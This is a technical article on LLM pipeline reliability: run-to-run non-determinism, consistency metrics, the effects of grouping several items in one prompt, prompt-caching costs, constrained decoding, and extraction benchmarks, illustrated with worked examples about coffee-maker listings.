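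Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changed slightly when their tests ran past midnight. This alone made outputs differ between GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant.

Small changes to the input can affect the output more than the server does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and in 57% of runs with slightly varied prompts. A nightly pipeline could easily introduce such variations, so it makes sense to compare the full prompts before blaming the server.

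### Four measures of consistency

How inconsistent a pipeline looks depends on what the test compares. In the made-up example below, a pipeline extracts the tank capacity of five coffee makers in each of four runs. The program stores only the number of ounces, and a search filter shows machines that hold at least 60 ounces.

| Item | True value | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
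| 1 | 67 | 67 oz | 67 oz | 67 oz | 67 oz |
| 2 | 60 | 60 oz | 60 ounces | 60 oz | 60 fl oz |
| 3 | 48 | 48 oz | 48 oz | 84 oz | 48 oz |
| 4 | 34 | 34 oz | 43 oz | 34 oz | 43 oz |
| 5 | 50 | 80 oz | 80 oz | 80 oz | 80 oz |

Four measures give four different pictures of these runs:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of items with the same text, character for character, in every run | 40% (items 1 and 5) |
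| Inconsistency rate | Share of items whose stored value differs in at least one run | 40% (items 3 and 4) |
| Decision flip rate | Share of items whose final decision differs between two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs | 10% (item 3, in half of the pairs) |
| Consistency score | Average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which an item is right | 0.65 |

Rabanser and colleagues propose the consistency score used here. The model always answers items 1 and 2 correctly and always answers item 5 incorrectly, so each of these three items scores 1. It answers item 3 correctly three times in four, which scores 0.25, and item 4 correctly half the time, which scores 0. The average is 3.25/5 = 0.65.

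The score is easier to interpret as a flip rate, the chance that one of two new runs of an item is right and the other is wrong. This chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 minus twice the flip rate. A score of 0.65 therefore means an average flip rate of 17.5%. With few runs, the score is biased upwards. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs per task, so a task that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

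For most pipelines, exact match overstates the problem. Item 2 fails it, but the program stores 60 every time and shoppers see no difference. Item 4 is worse, because a shopper who compares two machines may see the wrong capacity. Item 3 is worse still, because in one run a machine that is too small also appears in the search results. Wording matters if the text is the product, as with ad copy, or if an auditor wants to reproduce a report word for word. It can also matter when a program reads the answer, because a program that expects "oz" might reject "ounces" or store nothing.

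Item 5 looks perfect on all four measures, but it's wrong in every run because the model makes the same cup-size mistake that Pipeline A made earlier. Batch-invariant kernels would make such a mistake easier to find and debug, but they would also reproduce it in every run.

### What repeat-run studies found

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) published one of the first systematic studies, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and ran each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed (the starting number for any random choices). A model's accuracy differed by up to 15 points between its best and worst runs.

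Atil and colleagues also measured agreement separately for the full text and for the chosen answer, and the two rates often differed widely. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o never gave the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same answer every time on 95% of the questions. On college maths, it chose the same answer every time on only 50%. Longer outputs were less stable, which fits the explanation that every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs were fully repeatable.

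Those models are now old, and the multiple-choice questions were harder than reading a tank capacity from a listing. The Amazon pipeline's 93% agreement between runs is a better guide for extracting details from listings.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that outcome consistency was still low. Their web research and customer service tasks had many steps, so small differences between runs could grow more than in a single extraction. They also couldn't set the temperature of the reasoning models. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports the same restriction for some reasoning models, so a company using these may not be able to set the temperature to zero.

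Lowering the temperature, where the option exists, reduces variation between runs, but how much depends on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models grade the same answers repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's decision flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0.

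Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, studied 23 small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and three larger ones. They repeated general-knowledge and medical multiple-choice tests ten times at temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0, so most of the variation came from deliberately random sampling. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of the general-knowledge questions, and Llama 3.3 70B on 98%.

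In their results, overall accuracy barely changed between runs, even when individual answers did. At a temperature of 0.7, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 52% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, but it was consistent on only a quarter of the questions. A company that tracks only the overall error rate would not notice how many answers in its database were changing between runs.

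Llama 3.3 70B gave the wrong answer on about 19% of questions. On 18% of questions it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, so a majority vote across repeated runs would hardly help.

### The study of financial workflows

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a business pipeline. It tested five models on three tasks at two temperatures and ran each combination 16 times, for 480 runs in total. In the first task, models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. In the second, they wrote client summaries in a fixed JSON format. In the third, they turned plain-English requests into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The table shows the share of runs with identical text, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.2.

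| Model | Questions about reports | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 56% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% → 88% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% → 56% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% → 25% | 88% → 88% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% → 12.5% | 12.5% → 12.5% | 12.5% → 31% |

For every model except GPT-OSS-120B, answers to questions about reports drifted most, and database queries did not drift at all. This makes sense because there are many more ways to phrase an answer about a bank's risks than to write a simple query. With only 16 runs, however, the 95% confidence interval for even a 100% result extends down to 81%.

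These figures measure exact match, so they overstate how often the facts changed. Khatchadourian and Franco also define "factual drift", which counts two answers as different if they cite different sources or a number differs by more than 5%. A 5% tolerance may suit a written summary, but it's too loose for stored data. If one run stored a revenue of 4,812 and the next stored 4,650, the two would count as the same.

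To reduce drift, Khatchadourian and Franco set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and checked the format of the outputs. In the first task, a search step finds relevant passages in the reports and adds them to the prompt. If two passages tie in the ranking, their order can change between runs, which changes the prompt. To prevent this, the program broke ties by fixed rules based on the report section and passage ID. For the database queries, it also checked that the sums were within 5% of known totals.

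With these controls, Qwen2.5 7B gave identical outputs at temperature zero whether it handled 1, 4 or 16 requests at once. But the experiment varied only the temperature and the number of simultaneous requests, so it doesn't show how much the other controls contributed. For important decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco also recommend running the model several times and sending disagreements to a person.

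Khatchadourian and Franco's broader conclusion, that banks should prefer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because large ones are inherently inconsistent, goes well beyond their evidence. It rests heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, which vLLM lists among the models verified to work in its batch-invariant mode. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, and larger models were more consistent in the study by Pinhanez and colleagues. The way the provider served GPT-OSS-120B is a more likely cause of its inconsistency than its size. Khatchadourian and Franco both work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with a perfect score at temperature zero. They acknowledge that they measured repeatability and not correctness.

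### Temperature zero can make an estimate worse

Miller advises against testing a pipeline that normally runs at a higher temperature at temperature zero just to make the results look less noisy.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. An estimate of its accuracy then varies with which questions are sampled and with the randomness in the model's answer to each one. At a temperature of 1, these two sources contribute variances of 1/12 and 1/6 per question, for a total of 1/4.

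Setting the temperature to zero removes random variation between runs by making each item always succeed or always fail. An item that had a 51% chance of success now always succeeds, and one that had a 49% chance always fails. If the items' chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, while the total variance stays at 1/4.

At a temperature of 1, a tester can average out the randomness between runs by running each item several times, whereas at temperature zero extra runs would not help. Four runs per item cut the total variance to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. With 1,000 items, this lowers the standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 1.1.

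Testing at temperature zero can also bias the estimate. If the model's chance of being right varies evenly across items from 1/3 to 1, its average accuracy at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature zero, it gets every item above 1/2 right, which is 75% of them. A company that tested at temperature zero and ran its pipeline at temperature 1 would overestimate its accuracy by 8 points. If most items were below 1/2, the company would underestimate it.

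The pipeline itself can still run at temperature zero, which would make it more accurate in the last example, but the test has to use the same temperature.

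## Experiments that put several items in one prompt

A pipeline's instructions are often much longer than its items, and sending one item per request means paying for the instructions every time. A multi-item prompt sends them once per group. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and the espresso machine's listing takes 200. Sent alone, the listing uses 2,200 input tokens. In a group of 25, its share of the instructions is 80 tokens, so it uses 280 in total, which is 87% less.

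Real savings can be just as large. The advertising company Teads uses a model to tag adverts with features such as topic and sentiment. *PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for this task take about 8,500 tokens, while a typical advert title has 12 words. The instructions made up 94% of the input tokens Teads paid for, and putting 20 adverts in each prompt cut the cost by 89%.

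The saving depends on the rarely stated assumption that each item would get the same answer regardless of its position and what else the prompt contains. Xie and Alanwar (2026) call this property separability in *Judged in Company*. If it doesn't hold, the answer for the espresso machine can depend on which other listings arrived that night.

### Why separability can fail

A language model bases each new token on all the text before it. In a typical multi-item prompt, the texts of all the items come first and the answers follow in order. If *x* stands for all 25 texts and *y*₁ to *y*₂₅ for the answers, the probability of the whole output is:

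P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*₂₅ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₂₄)

Every factor depends on all 25 texts, and every factor after the first also depends on earlier answers. When the model answers the twelfth item, it has already processed the 24 other texts and written 11 answers. A well-trained model may learn to ignore most of that context, but its design does not guarantee that it will.

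In an example from Xie and Alanwar, Qwen3-4B graded a pupil's answer from a school science test. It marked the answer "correct" with 97% probability when grading it alone. It marked the same answer "partial" in two random groups of 25, with 100% and 85% probability, and "correct" in a third group.

### The case for grouping

*Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023), an early study with encouraging results, tested groups of up to six items on ten datasets, mainly with OpenAI's early Codex model. Putting six items in each prompt cut token costs by up to a factor of five. With the best group size for each dataset, accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +3.0 percentage points. When the researchers varied the group size on five datasets, accuracy dropped significantly at six items on four of them, so the largest saving and the best accuracy mostly came from different settings. Accuracy also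 fell more on longer inputs.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for grouping items, using newer models. Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 3,962 tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. For six of the eight, putting 100 tweets in each prompt saved over 80% of the token cost and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. That loss is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders, who differed on 6% to 21% of the labels.

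However, several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately when given larger groups. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring tweets helped the models judge where one category ends and the next begins. If so, a tweet's neighbours affect its label, and presumably they can also make it worse. The study used a single fixed shuffle and measured only accuracy, so it can't show how often a tweet's label would change if it were grouped with different tweets.

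### What happens when the groups change

Xie and Alanwar tested five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, with 2,000 items per task. The models rated how harmful social media comments were, graded pupils' short answers in science, and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Each task ended in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a review gave at least four stars. The models ran at temperature zero, first with one item per prompt and then with 25 items per prompt, grouped at random in three different ways.

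Some decisions change with almost any edit to a prompt, so the experiment included three baselines: renaming the items' labels, rewording the instructions, and running the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise. The table shows the share of decisions that differed between two random groupings, with the largest of the three baselines in brackets.

| Model | Harm | Science answers | Star ratings |
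|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harm and science answers. Size reduced these changes more in some model families than in others. Gemma-4-31B changed 8.4% of its harm decisions, a much smaller share than its smaller relative, but Qwen3-32B changed 14.6%, about the same share as Qwen3-8B.

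These changes hardly showed up in accuracy, which the study measured as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. For the five smaller models on harm and science answers, grouping changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Gemma-4-E4B's AUROC rose slightly, even though it flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them alone and only 31% in groups. A team that checked only AUROC would probably have approved the grouped prompts.

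Star ratings were much more stable because the task is easy. The models' AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks. Grouping the reviews differently still changed the written rating of 16% to 21% of them. Most of these changes, such as from four stars to five, did not affect whether a review got at least four stars. A pipeline that stores the rating would therefore have far more changes in its output than one that stores only the decision.

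Reading a tank capacity from a listing is probably closer to the star task than to judging harm, but the study did not test extraction. The Teads tags are more like product attributes. With GPT-4.1 nano, putting 20 adverts in a prompt raised the number of distinct tags from 156 to 249, although the tags predicted clicks about equally well (AUROC 0.608 before, 0.609 after). This change is fine for a click predictor, but it would make a search filter built on the tags look quite different.

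Grouping also makes answers less repeatable. If a nightly job groups listings in order of arrival, an old listing is grouped with different ones whenever other listings are added or removed. The model's answer for the old listing can then change, even on a server with batch-invariant kernels, because the prompt has changed. Fixing the groups would make the answers repeatable, but each answer would still depend on one arbitrary grouping.

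### How accuracy can hold while decisions change

Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments in two different groupings and makes 200 errors each time. If 130 of the errors are the same, each grouping also has 70 errors that the other gets right. Accuracy is 80% both times, but 140 decisions have flipped. In general, for yes-or-no decisions with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and a share *e*₁₂ of items that are wrong both times:

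flip rate = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂

Both findings can hold because Pipal and colleagues counted how many labels were right, whereas Xie and Alanwar checked whether each item kept the same label across groupings. With a 20% error rate in both groupings, the flip rate could be anything from 0% to 40%.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. The paper tested how two models picked relevant studies for five literature reviews, one study at a time and in groups of 20. Grouping changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review. In one review, the model's F2 score, which penalizes missed studies heavily, rose from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 decisions got worse and 29 got better.

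Llama's changes were not just noise, since none of its 6,642 decisions changed when Hida and colleagues added a sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the grouped prompts. GPT-5-mini changed 1.3% to 14.0% of its decisions when studies were grouped, but the extra sentence alone changed up to 9.3%, so less of GPT-5-mini's change can be attributed to grouping.

In the four reviews where few studies were relevant, grouping made Llama include 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points more of the studies. In the one review where about half were relevant, it included 25 points fewer. Llama may drift towards a middling share of "yes" answers in each group, although the evidence for the decrease comes from only one review. In a search for rare items, such as banned products, this drift would add many false flags.

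### Why small shifts flip many decisions

Xie and Alanwar model each decision as a hidden score that becomes a "yes" above some threshold. A new grouping moves the score a little. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the items' scores in two groupings, and let *D* = 1 − *ρ*, which is the share of the scores' variance that comes from the grouping. If the scores follow a normal distribution and half of the items are above the threshold, then:

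flip rate = arccos(1 − *D*)/π ≈ √(2*D*)/π

If the grouping contributes 1% of the variance, the flip rate is √0.02/π, or about 4.5%. If it contributes 10%, the flip rate is about 14%. The flip rate only about triples when the grouping's share of the variance grows tenfold, so even a tiny share flips a noticeable fraction of decisions.

The square root arises because a decision flips only if its score is close enough to the threshold for the shift to move it across. The typical size of a shift is its standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance, so the number of items close enough to flip grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

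The drop in AUROC, by contrast, is roughly proportional to the variance itself. In the same kind of model, if grouping contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same true label, an AUROC of 0.80 drops only to about 0.79. The measured values of *D* for the five smaller models were between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and science answers, and below 0.01 on star ratings.

### Order, position and neighbours

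A new random grouping changes which items share the prompt, where the item stands among them, and the order of the others. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar changed some of the three and held the others fixed. When Qwen3-8B judged comments for harm, a new grouping changed 14.9% of decisions on average over three pairs of groupings. Reshuffling the same 25 comments changed 12.8%, so the choice of neighbours accounts for the 2.1-point difference. Keeping the comment's position but replacing its neighbours changed 13.0%, so position accounts for 1.9 points. Most of the remainder comes from the order of the neighbours.

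Across the five smaller models, order accounted for 42% to 69% of the variance that grouping added, and position for 9% to 32%. In a later experiment with nine orders of each group, the neighbours accounted for 11% to 22%.

They also tested how much the other items influence a decision through their texts and how much through the model's earlier answers. They stopped the model just before it wrote its answer for one item, edited the text up to that point, and checked whether the answer changed. Replacing the earlier answers with those from a different group changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the other items' texts instead changed 9% to 26%. Some of these changes may come from the mismatch between texts and answers, since replacing both together changed fewer decisions than the two separate effects would suggest. Still, hiding the earlier answers from the model would probably not make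 its decisions independent.

Decisions were much more stable for items in the first position, where the answer can't depend on earlier ones. When the other items changed order, 4% of the decisions in that position changed, compared with 10% to 12% in the other positions tested.

Larger commercial models' scores also depend on the order of the items. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score documents for relevance, 20 to a prompt, and kept those above a cut-off. After they reshuffled the documents, the old and new sets of kept documents overlapped by 71% on average (documents in both sets divided by documents in either). Some of the difference is ordinary variation between runs, because they could not set GPT-5.4's temperature. None of their changes to the prompt made the decisions measurably more stable, but training Qwen3-4B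 with a penalty for inconsistent scores raised its overlap from 66% to 84%.

### What voting leaves behind

Xie and Alanwar reduced the flips between two groupings by running each group in several orders and taking the majority answer for each item. They tested this on harm and science answers with the five smaller models. Three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips, five left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60%. Nine orders also cost nine times as much as one, which in many pipelines more than cancels the saving from grouping.

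Voting does so little partly because each item has the same neighbours in every order. Even if neighbours had no effect, averaging the scores over nine orders would cut the variance by a factor of nine but the flips by a factor of only about three, because flips fall roughly with the square root of the variance. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold.

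Voting over entirely new groups also changes each item's neighbours, but most of the disagreement with single-item decisions remains. One random grouping disagreed with the single-item decision on 11% to 20% of items, and the majority of fifteen random groupings still disagreed on 8% to 18%. Most of the disagreement is therefore systematic, because being in a group shifts the decisions on certain items in the same direction nearly every time.

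The single-item decision is sometimes worse than the majority of fifteen. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority agreed with the human label on more than half of the items where the two differed. Voting can also help a weak model. At Teads, a vote over three orders raised GPT-4.1 nano's AUROC for clicks from 0.609 to 0.654 on a sample of only 500 adverts, but it reduced the saving from 89% to 67%. Voting gave no consistent benefit for the three stronger models that Koralewski and colleagues tested.

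### When groups get too large

*Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 1 to 64 items per prompt. Accuracy held up in groups of fewer than 16 news articles or fewer than 8 maths problems, then fell sharply, most of all for the smallest model. With very large groups, the models also produced repetitive or malformed output, which raised the cost again.

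In the study by Pipal and colleagues, most models handled 100 tweets per prompt, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points when a prompt held 250 or more, and many of their outputs did not parse. The safe number of items per prompt varies with the task and the model, so a company can't take it from somebody else's benchmark.

A collapse like this is easy to notice with a small labelled sample or a count of parsing errors. The flips start at much smaller group sizes. Xie and Alanwar found that with only five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the decisions on harm and science answers already differed from the single-item ones, and with fifty, 12% to 23% did. Smaller groups therefore prevent the collapse but do much less to prevent the flips.

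### A test that needs no labels

A team can measure the effect on its own data without knowing any correct answers. It takes a random sample of, say, 1,000 items and processes them four times: one per prompt, in random grouping A, in grouping A again with the item labels renamed, and in a new random grouping B. Then it counts how many final decisions differ. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

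| Comparison | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| Grouping A and the same groups with renamed labels | 3% |
| Grouping A and grouping B | 11% |
| Grouping A and one item per prompt | 13% |

The first row shows how much the decisions vary when the prompt changes trivially. The other rows are meaningful only when compared with it. Here, regrouping adds about 8 points. Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting all these figures for any pipeline that groups items. The team should also compare the share of "yes" answers in each run, since a shift like Gemma's from 49% to 31% matters even if the ranking is unchanged.

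To find out which method is more accurate, people need to check only the items where the two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, two methods that agree are either both right or both wrong, so those items don't affect which method is more accurate. In the example, people would check 130 items. If the single-item prompts were right on 80 of them and the grouped prompts on 50, single-item prompts would be 3 percentage points more accurate over the whole sample.

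### One item per prompt, with cached instructions

If each item is sent alone, its answer can't depend on other items, and this no longer has to cost much more. Many providers offer prompt caching, which means they store the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charge less for that text when later requests begin with it. According to Xie and Alanwar, cached text costs at most 10% of the normal input price for Anthropic's models and for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards.

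With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 200 tokens per listing and cached tokens at 10% of the normal price, the input cost per listing is as follows, in full-price tokens:

| Set-up | Instructions | Listing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt, no cache | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| One per prompt, cached | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Groups of 25, no cache | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Groups of 25, cached | 8 | 200 | 208 |

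Caching alone saves 82% here, and grouping alone saves 87%. When cached tokens cost 10% of the normal price, single-item prompts with cached instructions are cheaper than uncached groups of fewer than ten items. A company that runs its own model can reuse the instructions almost for free.

Caching works only if all the shared text comes before the item, so a template that ends with the question needs rearranging. Providers also cache only openings above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so the 2,000 tokens in this example would be too short for some. Caching and batch discounts can't always be combined. Teads already paid half price by using OpenAI's Batch API, which did not support caching for GPT-4.1 nano. For the models that allowed both discounts, caching cut the cost by 70% to 80%, and putting 20 items in each prompt then cut the remaining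 cost by 52% to 57%.

That further cut can still be small in dollars. With instructions as long as Teads's, and caching in both cases, single-item prompts would add about 810 full-price tokens per item to the bill compared with groups of 20. At $1 per million input tokens, the price Pipal and colleagues list for Claude Haiku 4.5, that comes to about $810 for a million items. This is cheap if the answers decide whose comments stay online, but Teads's tags only feed a click predictor, so it had good reason to group items.

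## Extraction tests with known answers

A tester needs documents with known correct values to find answers that are wrong in every run and every grouping. Researchers published several sets of such documents in 2026, and on most of them models produced valid output far more reliably than correct values. This is partly because of how software enforces a schema.

### How constrained decoding works

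OpenAI's and Anthropic's strict output modes use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the output. After the model scores the possible next tokens, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, scales up the rest to add up to 1, and picks from those. It then updates its place in the grammar and does the same for the next token.

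OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives the example of a schema with a single numeric field called "value". The output must begin with an opening brace. After the model writes `{"val`, a second opening brace would be invalid, so the software blocks it. The software therefore has to recompute the list of permitted tokens at every step.

The new probability of a permitted token *s* is *P*(*s*)/*Z*, where *P*(*s*) is the model's probability for *s* and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Any other token gets a probability of 0. For the espresso machine with the 67-ounce tank, a schema might require the capacity to be a number. The probabilities below are made up, and each value counts as one token for simplicity.

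| Next value | Model's own probability | With the schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 60% | 86% |
| 76 | 10% | 14% |
| "67 oz" (text) | 25% | 0% |
| null | 5% | 0% |

Here *Z* is 0.7. The constraint removes the text value, which would have failed the type check, but it also makes the wrong number more likely, because 76 is as valid as 67.

A badly designed schema can do more damage. Suppose the model is extracting the pump pressure for paper filters listed under coffee makers, which have no pump pressure, and it gives "null" a 90% probability, 15 bars 6% and 9 bars 4%. If the schema requires a number, the software blocks "null", and the pipeline stores 15 bars with 60% probability. Allowing "null" in the schema prevents this.

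Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Constrained Decoding*, that enforcing the schema cannot lower the probability of the right answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. The probability goes from *P* to *P*/*Z**, where *Z** is the product of the *Z* values along the way and is at most 1. In the tank example, it rises from 60% to 86%. In the filter example, the schema forbids the right answer, so the proof doesn't apply.

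Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Depending on the model, 79% to 100% of outputs were schema-valid without schema enforcement, and all were valid with it. Enforcement also improved some of the values. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and with enforcement they wrote them as correct numbers.

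Another task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without enforcement, because the schema accepted a single action. Llama 3.2 1B produced both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### What enforcement does to the values

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, measured the trade-off on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o write 995 emails from known records, such as sick notes and equipment requests, and asked 22 open models to recover the records. The table shows totals across all models for two of the five set-ups they tested. The first and last rows are counts of outputs, and the middle rows are counts of individual errors.

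| | Schema and example in the prompt | Same prompt, schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| No usable output | 1,597 | 18 |

Enforcement almost eliminated the loud failures, but the number of correct outputs fell slightly. Some of the extra wrong values come from outputs that would previously have failed to parse, so they don't reduce accuracy. That can't explain the result for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had only one failed output before enforcement but still dropped from 433 correct outputs to 364. A pipeline that retries failed items may be worse off if enforcement replaces those failures with wrong values that nobody notices.

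Researchers disagree about how often enforcing an output format makes answers worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of enforcing JSON from the effect of asking for it. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 (a noisy estimate) on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 open models and found that enforcement did not lower accuracy, and sometimes raised it, when the prompt and output format were the same. They attribute earlier reports of harm to comparisons between different prompts.

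The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the proof holds the model's reasoning fixed, while a grammar that applies from the first token may leave no room to reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this hurts small models most, because they often need to write out intermediate steps. Nguyen and colleagues also count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, which favours enforcement. That rule is right for a pipeline, but more lenient scoring would show less benefit.

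Extraction usually needs less reasoning than maths, and enforcing JSON output seems to have only a small effect on it. *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, found that most models extracted data slightly better with enforcement. Without it, the compressed models run locally in the study produced no valid JSON.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDF documents with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of the 210 outputs were valid, compared with only 37% when using each provider's strict mode.

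The guarantee covers only schemas that the provider accepts. Every provider rejected the CV schema, for which output had been valid 62% of the time without enforcement. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, the programmer Willison quotes an OpenAI employee who explains that OpenAI supports only part of the schema language to keep the service fast. The employee also warns that a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

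Where the providers accepted the schema, the results were mixed. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%, but GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6% to 51%. No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema in either mode. The obvious remedy is to split such a schema across several requests, but Ferguson and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the best scores range from 7% to 98%

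In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about PDF pages and 115 about recorded meetings. They call the last two sources "images" and "audio", but every model received a text transcript. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 one-page US government forms. They used a program to fill in the forms, so they knew almost exactly what each field contained.

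The table shows the model with the most correct values on each test.

| Test | Best model | Valid output | Correct values | Documents entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Output Benchmark, text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Same, images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Same, audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | Under 1% |
| VAREX, forms | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 98.0% | 82.8% |
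| ExtractBench, mixed PDFs | Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 6.9% | Not given |

The 6.9% is less alarming than it looks because invalid outputs score zero and the 369-field schema accounts for 84% of all fields. In its valid outputs, Gemini 3 Flash got 75% of fields right. Most of its invalid outputs were also easy to detect, since the JSON had a stray comma or the answer broke off early.

The errors in the Structured Output Benchmark, by contrast, are mostly silent. GPT-5.4's output on the text questions was valid 99.9% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

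Strict scoring explains part of the gap. A value counts only if it matches the key exactly, so "United States" scores zero where the key has "American", and a list of correct values in the wrong order also scores zero. With partial credit for shared words, the best audio score is 46% instead of 24%. Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, and newer models have since replaced many of those they tested.

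The tasks differ even more. A form has a label beside each value, and the median form in VAREX has 11 fields. A question about a meeting may depend on remarks scattered through a long transcript. The espresso listing is more like a form, while contracts and earnings calls are closer to meeting transcripts.

Accuracy on forms also depended on the text layout and image resolution the model received. Keeping the columns aligned when converting a form to text, instead of running the words together, raised accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points. Reducing the images to a quarter of their resolution cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 66% and Qwen3-VL 8B's from 97% to 57%. Changing the PDF converter can therefore reduce accuracy more than switching to a cheaper model.

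Some small models copied the schema into their answer, or wrapped the values in parts of it, instead of filling it in. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 34% overall but 92% on the documents where it didn't do this. Another 2-billion-parameter model stopped doing this after it was trained for extraction, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 91%.

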